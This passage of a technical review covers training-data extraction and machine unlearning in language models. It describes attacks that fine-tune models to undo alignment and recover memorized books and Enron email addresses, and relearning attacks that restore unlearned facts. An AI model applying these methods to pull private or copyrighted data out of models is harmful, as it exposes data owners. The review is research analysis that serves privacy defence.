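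Developers have practical reasons to break this condition themselves. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the FlexOlmo approach to later training stages, such as teaching a model to follow instructions and use tools. Freezing the shared layers made the results much worse, so they let each expert's training change those layers, averaged the resulting versions, and trained the router on examples from all the experts' domains. The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything. But deleting an expert would leave its contribution in the averaged layers and the router. Morrison and colleagues designed the system for replacing experts and did not test it for data removal.

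A developer who has kept the separate versions can average them again without the deleted one and retrain the router. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) compares ways of handling the average when experts leave, and recommends keeping the old average only if perfect removal is unnecessary. A third party who has fine-tuned the merged model cannot do this, because fine-tuning mixes the contributions.

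How much passes from an expert to the rest of a large model has to be measured experimentally. The closest experiment concerns knowledge of a topic rather than particular records. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, added new experts to existing models and moved hazardous biological knowledge into them. They fine-tuned one of these models on 250 million tokens with the new experts still in place, then removed those experts. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, the original model scored 83.2%. Without the new experts, the model scored 32.4% before fine-tuning and 42.8% after it. A model treated with the strongest conventional unlearning method they tested went from 44.1% to 78.3%.

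The separation kept most of the knowledge out of the other weights, but it did not keep the score all the way down. The test cannot show whether the extra ten points came from the experts or from the new training data. It also does not show what would happen if a third party fine-tuned the public version, because the experts were present throughout the fine-tuning.

For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training each expert with differential privacy before adding it to the model, which may otherwise leak training documents. When the model included the mathematics expert, they could extract 0.7% of 10,000 documents from that expert's training data, compared with 0.1% from a public model not trained on them. If an owner trains both the expert and its router entry with differential privacy, the owner's (ε, δ) bound holds whether the expert is deleted before or after fine-tuning, because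 anything that fine-tuning moves from the expert into the shared weights is post-processing.

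## How much earlier training data can fine-tuning bring back out?

For a model with neither a finite ε nor a certificate of removal, only experiments can show how much of the original training data comes out after fine-tuning. When a fine-tuned model produces a passage from an old document, the passage may also have been in the fine-tuning data, or the model may have guessed it from the prompt. It is easy to check the fine-tuning data but much harder to rule out guessing, which is the subject of most of the disagreement over the published results.

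### Undoing a model's chat training

After pretraining, developers usually align a model by training it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. An aligned model tends to reply to a passage instead of continuing it, so the usual extraction test finds little. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) developed two attacks that undo alignment. They recovered thousands of training examples from models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, counting only matches at least 50 tokens long. One attack used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Cooper, a co-author, explains that the fine-tuning was meant to disable the alignment so that the model would again produce text from its earlier training. The recovered text included parts of *New York Times* articles.

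So fine-tuning can expose pretraining data even when the developer keeps the weights private. The thousands of examples recovered in the experiment are only a lower limit on how much can be exposed.

An earlier study, *The Janus Interface* (2023), fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and the open model LLaMA-2-7b on real pairs of private facts, such as a name and the matching email address. The models then revealed more personal data from their earlier training than they did under the best prompt-only attacks. The attack was cheap, and the fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Microsoft had no effective defence against it. Both models are now old, and the attack required real records of the same kind as the ones the attacker wanted, which a stranger who has only downloaded a model may not have.

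### Novels from summaries

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tried to recover 81 copyrighted books from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which newer models have since surpassed. They fine-tuned each model on one author's books to expand summaries of passages into the passages themselves. They then gave it summaries of passages from a different book and compared its output with the original. For 30 of the test books, they fine-tuned the models on other books by the same author. For the remaining 51, by 32 authors including Margaret Atwood and Stephen King, they fine-tuned the models on books by Haruki Murakami.

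The main results use book memorization coverage. The model writes 100 versions of each passage of 300 to 500 words. Any run of at least five consecutive words in these versions counts as a match if it occurs anywhere in the book. Coverage is the share of the book's words that the matches cover after removing five-word runs that also appear in the summary.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage and never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35.2% coverage with fine-tuning data from the test book's author and 48.5% with data from Murakami. The highest coverage was 91.9%, for GPT-4o on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

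Fine-tuning on a different author may have worked better because the books in the two groups were different. The Murakami group included bestsellers such as *The Hunger Games* and *A Game of Thrones*, and coverage was higher for books with more ratings on Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70). When Liu and colleagues replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors in five further tests, the results hardly changed. Coverage seems to depend much more on the test book than on the author used for fine-tuning.

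The fine-tuned models also produced long passages word for word. The longest was 467 consecutive words (about 620 tokens) of *The Hunger Games*, from GPT-4o. Even across the roughly two million outputs that GPT-4o wrote for the 81 books, a passage this long is unlikely to appear unless the correct tokens have an average probability of about 0.98 or higher. Fine-tuned models can therefore come close to the probability of 0.99 per token at which a memorized passage becomes easy to extract.

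### Real novels and synthetic stories

Liu and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning text, using *The Handmaid's Tale* as the test book. Fine-tuning on public-domain novels by Virginia Woolf brought out about as much of it as fine-tuning on copyrighted novels. Short stories written by another language model brought out much less. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had 6.3% coverage of the book, and its longest match was 18 words.

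| Model | Coverage after synthetic stories | Coverage after Murakami | Longest passage after synthetic stories | Longest passage after Murakami |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 72.3% | 18 words | 425 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 70.8% | 64 words | 326 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.3% | 50.6% | 90 words | 244 words |

The long passages cannot have come from the fine-tuning data, since neither Murakami nor Woolf wrote *The Handmaid's Tale*. Learning the task's format is not enough to explain them either, because the synthetic stories taught the same format.

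Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings back memorized text when the fine-tuning data overlaps with the pretraining data, as Woolf's novels very probably do. But the synthetic stories also differ from Woolf's novels in that they are not literary prose, and a model that has learned to write like a novelist may be more likely to reproduce a novel it has memorized. Fine-tuning on real novels published after the model's training data ended would separate the two explanations. The comparison also covers only one test book, so the size of the difference may not be typical.

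### The dispute over coverage

Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction but rejects the coverage figures. His main objection is that a five-word match, such as "two cups on the table", is far too short, since the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

Pooling the outputs makes this worse, because a book with 300 passages leads to 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book itself, and one match covers a phrase everywhere it occurs in the book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was supposed to reproduce.

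Cooper's second objection is that the summaries may reveal the text. They keep the original order of events, and by Liu and colleagues' own measurements they contain on average 57% of a passage's names and 20% of its content words. For example, if a summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided late one night to go down to the marsh, a model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" by rearranging those words. If the book has the same sentence, all eight words count as memorized, because the summary shares no five-word run with that sentence. Cooper also found that the published code instructed GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order.

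Cooper wants the whole procedure repeated on books the models cannot have seen, such as those published after their training data ended, to find out how much coverage comes from coincidence and leaked words. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories does not replace this test, because it changes the fine-tuning data but not the test book. Cooper also points out that Liu and colleagues are inconsistent in calling the 19.4% result after synthetic stories "near-zero extraction", since the same figure would count as a fifth of the book in the main experiment.

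A later version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports two controls. The first compares pairs of unrelated books, without any model, and finds an average coverage of 0.9%. The second compares what the fine-tuned models wrote from summaries of one book with an unrelated book, and finds an average of 11.1%.

The controls partly address the first objection. Ordinary phrases common to any two pieces of fiction account for about 11 points of coverage, less than a third of the average for books by the same author and less than a quarter of the average in the Murakami experiments. But 11.1% is higher than the 7.4% that GPT-4o scored before fine-tuning, when writing about the right book. Part of the rise after fine-tuning therefore comes from the models writing more like novelists, so the reported increases of up to fifteen times overstate how much more memorized text came out.

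The controls do not address leakage. When the summary describes one book and the comparison is with another, the summary's names and events don't help match the text. Only a summary of the test book can leak that book's words, so the control that Cooper asked for is still missing.

Liu and colleagues also tested for leakage by checking, across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, whether summaries that share more with the original passage lead to longer matches. The correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.09. If leakage produced most of the matches, one would expect a clearer relationship. However, the check uses only the longest match for each passage, so a few very long memorized passages could hide an effect on the many short ones. Leakage is probably not the main cause of the coverage, but nobody yet knows how many points it contributes.

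### What the long passages show

The results that survive Cooper's critique are still substantial. Liu and colleagues list the longest passage each model reproduced in a single output for each book. If we count only passages that meet the usual minimum of 37 words, GPT-4o reproduced one from none of the 81 books before fine-tuning and from 63 afterwards.

Leakage also cannot explain some of these passages, because the prompt summarized a different part of the book. Of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 39.9% came from a passage other than the one summarized in the prompt, compared with 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. One passage in Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* came out in response to 23 different summaries. The reproduced passages tended to resemble the summary in content, so the models seem to have recalled a similar scene they had memorized instead of writing the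 requested one.

The long matches also give a cautious estimate of how much of a whole book the model can reproduce. Fine-tuned GPT-4o produced 551 separate runs of more than 20 words from *The Handmaid's Tale*, which is at least 11,571 words, or about an eighth of a novel of around 90,000 words. The reported coverage of the book was 72%. The true amount is probably between these two figures, and for many other books it is much smaller. For Emily Henry's *Beach Read*, GPT-4o's coverage was 38%, but its longest match was only 17 words.

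The extracted text is not a usable copy of a book. The matches are scattered among other text, and someone needs the original both to write the summaries and to identify the genuine matches. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs cost at least $11,500, or about $140 a book. These limits matter for the copyright question of whether the output could replace the original, but they matter less for a promise about training data, because a publisher who wants to show that a model contains its book already has a copy.

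### How much the alignment was hiding

Another experiment used Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta has released both the pretrained weights and an aligned version. The pretrained version reached 92.0% coverage, with matches of up to 2,680 consecutive words. Alignment reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning the aligned version raised it back to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Cooper's doubts about the measure also apply to these percentages, but a summary could not supply a match as long as 2,680 words.

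Fine-tuning seems here to restore access that the model had before alignment. Anyone who can download the pretrained weights can skip the fine-tuning and get more text. The attack therefore matters most for models that developers offer only in aligned form, which include almost all closed models. Developers of closed models can also check the output before it reaches the user. Gemini often returned an empty answer with the title of the book it was about to quote, but enough text got through to produce the results above.

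The experiments with books are weak evidence about whether fine-tuning can bring back a document that appears only once in the training data, because popular novels exist in many copies and people quote them constantly. Liu and colleagues searched two public collections of web text, totaling about 8 trillion tokens, for the longest passages that the models had reproduced. About 90% of those over 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when they ignored capitalization and punctuation. They also found 80 of the 81 books in at least one of two large collections of pirated books. A private letter has no such copies, and nobody has shown how often fine-tuning brings one back.

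### Names and email addresses

Personal data usually come in pieces too short for a 50-token minimum to make sense. An email address has only a few tokens, and an attacker may be able to guess it from the person's name. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) accounted for such guesses in *Sleeping Secrets* by including a model that had never seen the addresses.

The experiment used 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a bankrupt energy company, and set aside 100 pairs as targets. Each of six small models, with 0.1 billion to 4 billion weights, first learned the pairs and then trained on Wikipedia articles, which made it worse at recalling the pairs. The experiment tested whether someone who had only this final model could recover the addresses without any genuine records to fine-tune on.

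The attack fine-tunes the model on its own guesses. The model generates addresses for a list of names, and the attack trains a low-rank adapter on the ones to which the model assigns the highest probability, without checking whether they are correct. One round raised the number of correct target addresses by 6 to 21 out of 100, depending on the model. The largest gain was in GPT-2 Medium, which went from 42 to 63. Training that model on 50 real name-address pairs, as in *The Janus Interface*, would have added only 3.3 more.

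In another test, the names used for fine-tuning excluded the targets and everyone else whose address the model had learned, and none of the 1,500 guesses for each model contained a target address. GPT-2 Medium still went from 42 correct addresses to about 57, so the fine-tuning did not simply teach the models the answers.

Li and colleagues then attached the adapters trained for GPT-2 Medium to a matching model that had never seen the 100 targets. The table gives the number of correct addresses out of 100.

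| GPT-2 Medium | No adapter | Adapter trained on randomly chosen guesses | Adapter trained on the likeliest guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had seen the targets | 42 | 53 | 63 |
| Had never seen them | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The second model's 13 correct answers are presumably guesses, since company email addresses often follow from the person's name. Up to 50 of the 63 recovered addresses therefore depend on the earlier training. This is much better evidence than a rise in accuracy alone, because learning the usual format of an Enron address should have helped both models. But an adapter fits the weights it was trained on, so it may work less well on another model for reasons unrelated to memory. Training a new adapter for the second model would have removed this doubt.

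In further tests, mixing up the names before fine-tuning left the average at 63, but replacing them with one general question removed the gain entirely. So the adapter probably restores the model's tendency to answer a name with an address, rather than strengthening the link between any particular name and address. Which address the model gives would then depend on what it has retained about the pair.

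The attack recovered far fewer addresses when Li and colleagues replaced them with random strings unrelated to the names. A model may be able to infer most of an address from the name and a pattern, so it needs to have memorized only a little of it, but it must have memorized all of a random account number to reproduce it. The attack also failed on models that had gone through NPO, an unlearning method that trains a model to make chosen answers less likely. After moderate NPO, the attack changed the number of correct addresses only from 71.0 to 71.3, and after stronger NPO the number stayed at 32.0. The models could already produce many addresses before the attack, so NPO had not removed them all, and a different attack might recover more.

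### When further training makes a model forget

Fine-tuning can also reduce what a model reveals. In *Sleeping Secrets*, training on Wikipedia made the addresses harder to recover, and alignment made the novels harder to extract from Llama 3.1 405B. In the *TMI!* experiments, heavier fine-tuning weakened the traces of pretraining.

Even fine-tuning that teaches the right format may bring out no additional training data. The longest passage of *The Handmaid's Tale* that GPT-4o reproduced was still 18 words after fine-tuning on synthetic stories. A hospital that tunes a model on its discharge letters may therefore make it reveal less of the original training data than before. But the developer cannot rely on this, because the next person can choose different data. In Li and colleagues' work, GPT-2 Medium no longer produced many addresses in ordinary use, but one adapter brought 21 of them back.

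Fine-tuning on other people's data can also affect what a model reveals about a person. Li and colleagues cite *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that changes to one set of personal records can affect how a model behaves on related ones. If a developer tests whether a model reveals Anna's email address, the result may no longer hold after somebody fine-tunes the model on her colleagues' addresses, even if hers is not among them.

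## Do unlearned language models stay unlearned after fine-tuning?

When developers try to remove something from a large language model, they nearly always use behavioural unlearning, which they judge only by the model's answers. In most published tests, some of the removed content came back after further fine-tuning. How much came back is less certain, because the model may instead have learned the content afresh, guessed it, or merely regained its ability to write sensible sentences. Fine-tuning can also bring back training text that nobody tried to remove.

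### Three common methods

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with text y. Gradient ascent changes the weights to minimize

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y|x)

This logarithm has no lower limit, so the method has no natural stopping point, and running it too long damages the model's other abilities. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the method to remove 400 questions and answers about invented authors from a Llama 2 model. Every answer about those authors turned into gibberish, and the model could no longer answer questions about the other authors. Developers therefore usually minimize L_forget + λ · L_retain, where L_retain is the model's error on the retain set and λ sets its weight.

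Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler version. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. NPO minimizes

L_NPO = average over the forget set of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, it is about 0.4 when the answer is a million times less likely than at the start.

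Representation misdirection (RMU) works inside the model. At each layer, a model represents a piece of text as long lists of numbers. Let h(x) be this representation of text x at a chosen layer, h₀(x) the same representation in the original model, u a fixed random direction and c a constant. RMU minimizes

L_RMU = average over the forget set of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · average over the retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

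RMU's forget term pushes the representations of all texts in the forget set towards the same meaningless one, and its retain term penalizes changes to the representations of other texts. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal and RMU as suppression, but none of the three comes with a proof that the information is gone from the weights.

### What the fine-tuning data can show

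Researchers test whether unlearning lasts by fine-tuning the unlearned model and asking it about the forget set again. The fine-tuning data determines what they can conclude.

Any model fine-tuned on the forget set itself will eventually learn the content, so only the speed of learning is informative. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that the number of fine-tuning steps means little without a baseline. Slow relearning also does not prove removal, because some methods aim specifically to slow fine-tuning down.

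Other researchers fine-tune on related text that leaves the answers out. For example, they may train a model on facts about most of the characters in a novel and then ask about the one they left out. A correct answer is good evidence of recovery unless the model could infer it from the new text. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier experiment that tried to bring back knowledge of Harry Potter by fine-tuning on the first three books. Those books directly answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are.

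Unrelated, harmless text cannot teach a model the answers, and it is closest to what most people use for fine-tuning. But it can raise a test score even when the model recovers none of what it unlearned. Many tests measure word overlap, the share of the expected answer's words that the model's answer contains in the same order, so a model can get a fair score just by writing a fluent sentence of the right kind. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on the invented authors scored 0.91, and a model that had never seen them still scored 0.38. If unlearning has reduced a model to gibberish, harmless fine-tuning could therefore raise its score from 0 to 0.3 just by restoring its fluency.

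In each case, distinguishing recovery from fresh learning requires a reference model that was never trained on the removed data and is then fine-tuned in the same way. Few researchers have the resources to train one when the removed data comes from pretraining. They therefore often use invented facts, which a model can learn in a short, easily repeated fine-tuning run, or facts so arbitrary that a reference model could only guess them.

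### Relearning from related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues used both invented and real books. The invented ones came from the TOFU benchmark, which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. They used gradient ascent to remove ten authors from a small model, Phi-1.5. They then chose one book by each author and fine-tuned the model only on questions and answers that did not mention those books.

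One of these authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, is supposed to have written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. Given a list of his books that began with the first title, the unlearned model continued it with "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on questions that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, the model produced *Le Petit Sultan* again. A reference model would have had almost no chance of producing that title.

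The attack recovered more than 70% of the missing titles when the unlearning had been light. It worked less well after longer unlearning, and the success rate fell again if fine-tuning continued beyond 40 steps. So a single attack may miss content that a slightly different attack would find.

For the real books, Hu, Fu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 on the Harry Potter novels and discussions of them, then trained it to give other answers. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". The researchers then fine-tuned it on excerpts from the books, leaving out every sentence with "Hermione" or "Granger", and it answered "Hermione Granger" again. This is weaker evidence than the results for the invented titles because Llama 2's pretraining data almost certainly included text about Hermione, so a reference model that skipped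 only the first round of fine-tuning might also have given her name.

In another experiment, a model was trained to memorize text from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then to unlearn it. Fine-tuning on general descriptions of the main characters, written by GPT-4 and containing no text from the novels, made the model complete sentences from the book again.

### Facts that cannot be inferred from one another

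Deeb and Roger began with a strict definition, under which an unlearning method has removed a fact only if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the fact been different. For example, the weights would have to be the same if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If Y is the founding year and U(θ) the unlearned weights, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) must be zero, so that nobody could learn anything about the year from the weights. The model with a single weight fails this test because the sign of its weight still reveals the secret.

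Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. One of their datasets lists twentieth-century events and their years. Knowing some of the years helps little in working out the others. Deeb and Roger split the facts at random into five groups of 157 and used each method to remove all five from Llama 3 8B. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. If the model had lost the facts, it should do no better than guessing on the fifth group.

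The researchers tested unlearning by gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers, and counted only runs in which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. They divided the unlearned model's accuracy after the fine-tuning attack by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% with every unlearning method.

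The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses because the tests were multiple-choice. Suppose the questions have four options and the original model gets 80% right. Recovering 88% of that accuracy means scoring about 70%, while a model with no knowledge would score about 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 31%. Most of the knowledge therefore survived. With personal data, someone who already knew four-fifths of the facts in a deletion request might be able to recover the rest from the model.

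The attack worked less well on randomly generated names and birth years, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning just before they removed them. They warn that tests on such recently taught facts may make unlearning look more durable than it is for pretraining data. The warning also applies to TOFU, because models learn about its fictitious authors in the same way.

### Topic or sentence form

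Another of Deeb and Roger's tests used whole school and university subjects as the groups. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) highlights one result in which fine-tuning on subjects such as chemistry brought back answers about business. Chemistry and business have little in common, which raises the question of what fine-tuning data needs to share with the forget set to restore unlearned answers.

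Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this with BLUR, a benchmark that includes fine-tuning data at three levels of relevance to the forget set. For Harry Potter, the levels from most to least relevant are text about Harry himself, text about wizards and magic, and "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. For a second forget set, which covers 200 famous people, they are text about films and celebrities, text about car brands, and the same filler. The table gives word overlap with the original model's answers. SCRUB is an unlearning method that pushes a model's predictions away from the original ones on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set.

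| Forget set | Method | After unlearning | Most relevant text | Less relevant text | Filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people | NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
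| Famous people | SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on more relevant text restores more of the unlearned knowledge. The Harry Potter results fit this, but text about car brands restored nearly as much as text about celebrities. The study also has no reference model, so some of the increases may only reflect more fluent answers. The one clear gain from filler text supports this possibility, because it came from SCRUB on Harry Potter, which had left far more garbled answers than the other two methods.

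Yoon, Hong and colleagues repeated these tests and found the comparison flawed. The fine-tuning sets differ in size, so one pass over a larger set updates the weights more times. Scores also rise and fall during fine-tuning, so the result depends on when it stops. When they used the same number of steps for every set and counted the best score reached during fine-tuning, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter, the filler did about as well as the other sets.

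They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic, and tested this on TOFU. They removed ten authors from a Llama 2 model, then tried to recover the authors' full names using two fine-tuning sets. One set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for full names in the same form as the test questions, but only for authors the model was supposed to remember.

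After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, fine-tuning on questions about other authors restored more of the forgotten names than fine-tuning on further questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the forgotten authors recovered nothing, while questions of the same form about other authors restored names within a few steps. After SCRUB, the questions about other authors restored the forgotten names completely.

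The successful set contained none of the names that the model had to produce, although the unsuccessful set did, so the model cannot have relearned the names from it. The model could hardly have guessed them either, since only an exact full name counted as correct. These results are therefore convincing even without a reference model.

The result also fits earlier experiments. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned on questions in the same multiple-choice format as their tests. In *Sleeping Secrets*, mixing up the names did not weaken the attack on email addresses, but using one general question instead did. Yoon, Hong and colleagues attribute the effect to unlearning that suppresses the standard wording of the answers more than the names in them. They found that paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning made the names much harder to recover.

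It is less clear how far this applies outside TOFU, because TOFU's questions follow fixed templates, and letters and news articles do not. Yoon, Hong and colleagues also use sentence form to explain the BLUR results. But on their own measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the three Harry Potter sets differ in similarity to the test questions by only about 0.01, which is too little to explain much.

The finding is still a problem for companies that offer fine-tuning as a service. They could reject data about people who have asked for removal, but would have no obvious reason to reject harmless questions about other people. Adapters, the usual choice for fine-tuning, also brought back forgotten names faster than full fine-tuning did.

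### Two methods from 2026

Newer methods suppress content more thoroughly and damage the model less. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) trains an adapter that makes the model uncertain about each token in the forget set. It stops training on a token once the model's uncertainty about it reaches 70% of the maximum, and it repairs the model on the retain set before every forgetting step. After BLADE removed a tenth of the TOFU authors from Llama 3.2 1B, the model's answers had a word overlap of only 0.04 with the forgotten answers.

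A model retrained without those authors scored 0.38, so BLADE's answers are further from the retrained model's than its score alone suggests. BLADE sometimes answers questions about forgotten authors with strings that are not language, which could reveal to an outsider which authors had asked for removal. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also combine forgetting and general usefulness into one score, on which BLADE gets 0.80 and the retrained model 0.68. Because this score ranks the retrained model below BLADE, it does not measure how closely unlearning matches retraining.

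When the researchers fine-tuned the BLADE models on the forget set for a single pass, this score fell by 69% on average, to roughly 0.25. On the smaller model, that is about the same as the score of SimNPO, a variant of NPO that had barely unlearned the authors in the first place. The score of PDU, the strongest rival method, fell by 61%. The researchers used only one random seed and did not run the test on the retrained model. Its score would have fallen too, because it would have learned the authors for the first time, so it is unclear how much of the 69% drop reflects recovered knowledge rather than new learning.

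Lu and colleagues did compare their method, DareU, with a retrained model. DareU trains a classifier to guess which data owner's text an answer came from, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that the classifier does not trace to the forget set. On TOFU, this brought the Llama 2 model to a word overlap of 0.41 on the forgotten authors, close to the retrained model's 0.38.

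They then fine-tuned all the models on the forget set and plotted how much word overlap each one gained. DareU gained more slowly than gradient ascent, NPO and a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know". This comparison favours DareU, because the gradient-ascent model started from 0 and had almost twice as much overlap to gain. The retrained model is a fairer comparison because it started from nearly the same level as DareU. DareU relearned faster than the retrained model, so it had probably kept some trace of the forgotten authors.

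On real text, the gap between DareU and retraining was visible before any fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues removed 400 scientific abstracts from the same model. Word overlap with the forgotten abstracts was 0.46 with DareU and 0.17 after retraining. A membership test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, scored 0.88 on the DareU model and 0.58 on the retrained one.

### Quantization

A third party can also change an unlearned model without training it. Hu, Kale and colleagues list compression among the simple changes that can reveal supposedly unlearned knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, which *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) cites, is about quantization, one form of compression.

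Unlearning usually changes each weight very little, because larger changes would damage the model. To unlearn Harry Potter, for example, Yoon, Hong and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth, so with their optimizer each step moves a weight by roughly one millionth at most. After 100 steps, a weight has moved by about 0.0001. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.08 and 0.08 and is rounded to 4 bits. The 16 permitted values are about 0.01 apart, so only about 1% of the weights end up at a different value than they would have without unlearning. At 8 bits, about 16% would.

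4-bit rounding cancels the change unlearning made to about 99% of the weights, but it moves the rest about a hundred times further than unlearning did, so the average change across all the weights stays about the same. Rounding therefore does not necessarily undo 99% of the unlearning. Whether the forgotten content returns depends on how the model responds to this much coarser change, which can only be determined by testing the rounded model. The developer tested only the unrounded weights, so that result does not settle the question.

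Neither the BLADE paper nor the DareU paper reports a test with quantized weights. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested paraphrased questions, prompts designed to get around the unlearning, membership inference and relearning, and Lu and colleagues tested paraphrases and relearning. With BLADE, the developer also has to decide how to release the adapter that does the unlearning. If the adapter is a separate file, quantizing the base weights leaves it intact, but anyone can delete it and get the original model back. Merging it into the weights prevents this, but quantization then also rounds the changes that produce the unlearning.

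## Why does fine-tuning undo unlearning, and can that be prevented?

Fine-tuning on harmless text can bring back a name that a model has unlearned, so the weights must still hold it in some form. Researchers have tried to work out where the name remains and why fine-tuning recovers it so easily, and they have built defences based on their answers. The best defences hold up well against some kinds of fine-tuning, but none comes with a proof that the information is gone.

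### Suppression on top of stored content

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's internal representations of the same text before and after unlearning, in five languages. The representations hardly change in the first two-thirds of the layers, though they change slightly more for Chinese. In the later layers, they change sharply. So unlearning seems mainly to change how the model turns stored content into words.

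Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the suppression itself. They call each number in a model's internal representations a neuron, and score its influence on a forgotten answer:

influence = the neuron's value × the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that value

A neuron's score is positive if it makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. Real erasure should shrink the positive scores. Yang and colleagues used several common methods to unlearn facts about celebrities from a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights. With most methods, the negative influence grew by more than the positive influence shrank. They call the neurons that come to suppress the answer "spurious unlearning neurons". If they are right, fine-tuning can bring the answer back just by disturbing these neurons.

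They also checked whether the model's intermediate layers ranked the right answer above a random wrong one. A model with no information about the answer would do so half the time. After gradient ascent with a retain term, layers 18 to 27 did so about 20% of the time. An outsider could pick the lower-ranked answer and be right about 80% of the time, so these layers still reveal the fact.

Their defence, SSIUU, adds a penalty to the unlearning loss when the influence of a negative neuron changes between training steps. Training then has to weaken the neurons that support the answer, rather than just growing inhibitors. To test it, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and asked about the rest. In a separate test, they fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless instruction-following examples. The table shows the results for the Llama model, which answered 89.2%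 of the questions about retained facts correctly before unlearning.

| Method | Forgotten facts, after fine-tuning on a tenth of them | Forgotten facts, after harmless fine-tuning | Retained facts, before any fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 58.4% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 48.1% | 33.3% | 81.0% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | 77.6% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 77.8% |
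| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 84.7% |

The questions had three options, and the researchers tested only those that the unlearned model got wrong, so every model started at 0%. A model that had lost the facts and guessed afresh would score 33%. The first column therefore shows clear recovery for both kinds of gradient ascent and for RMU. The second column shows no clear recovery for any method, although on a Qwen model of the same size, harmless fine-tuning after gradient ascent did bring facts back, with a score of 63.6%. SSIUU's 14.8% is below guessing, probably because the model mostly kept its earlier wrong answers. Its suppression is stable, but the score is weak evidence that the facts are gone.

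The results on TOFU's invented authors are more favourable to SSIUU. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten questions raised its word overlap on the others from 0.18 to 0.32, while gradient ascent with a retain term rose from 0.19 to 0.45. Models never trained on these invented authors scored about 0.38 in other researchers' tests, so SSIUU's rise may reflect only the style of the answers.

### Why harmless text pushes in the right direction

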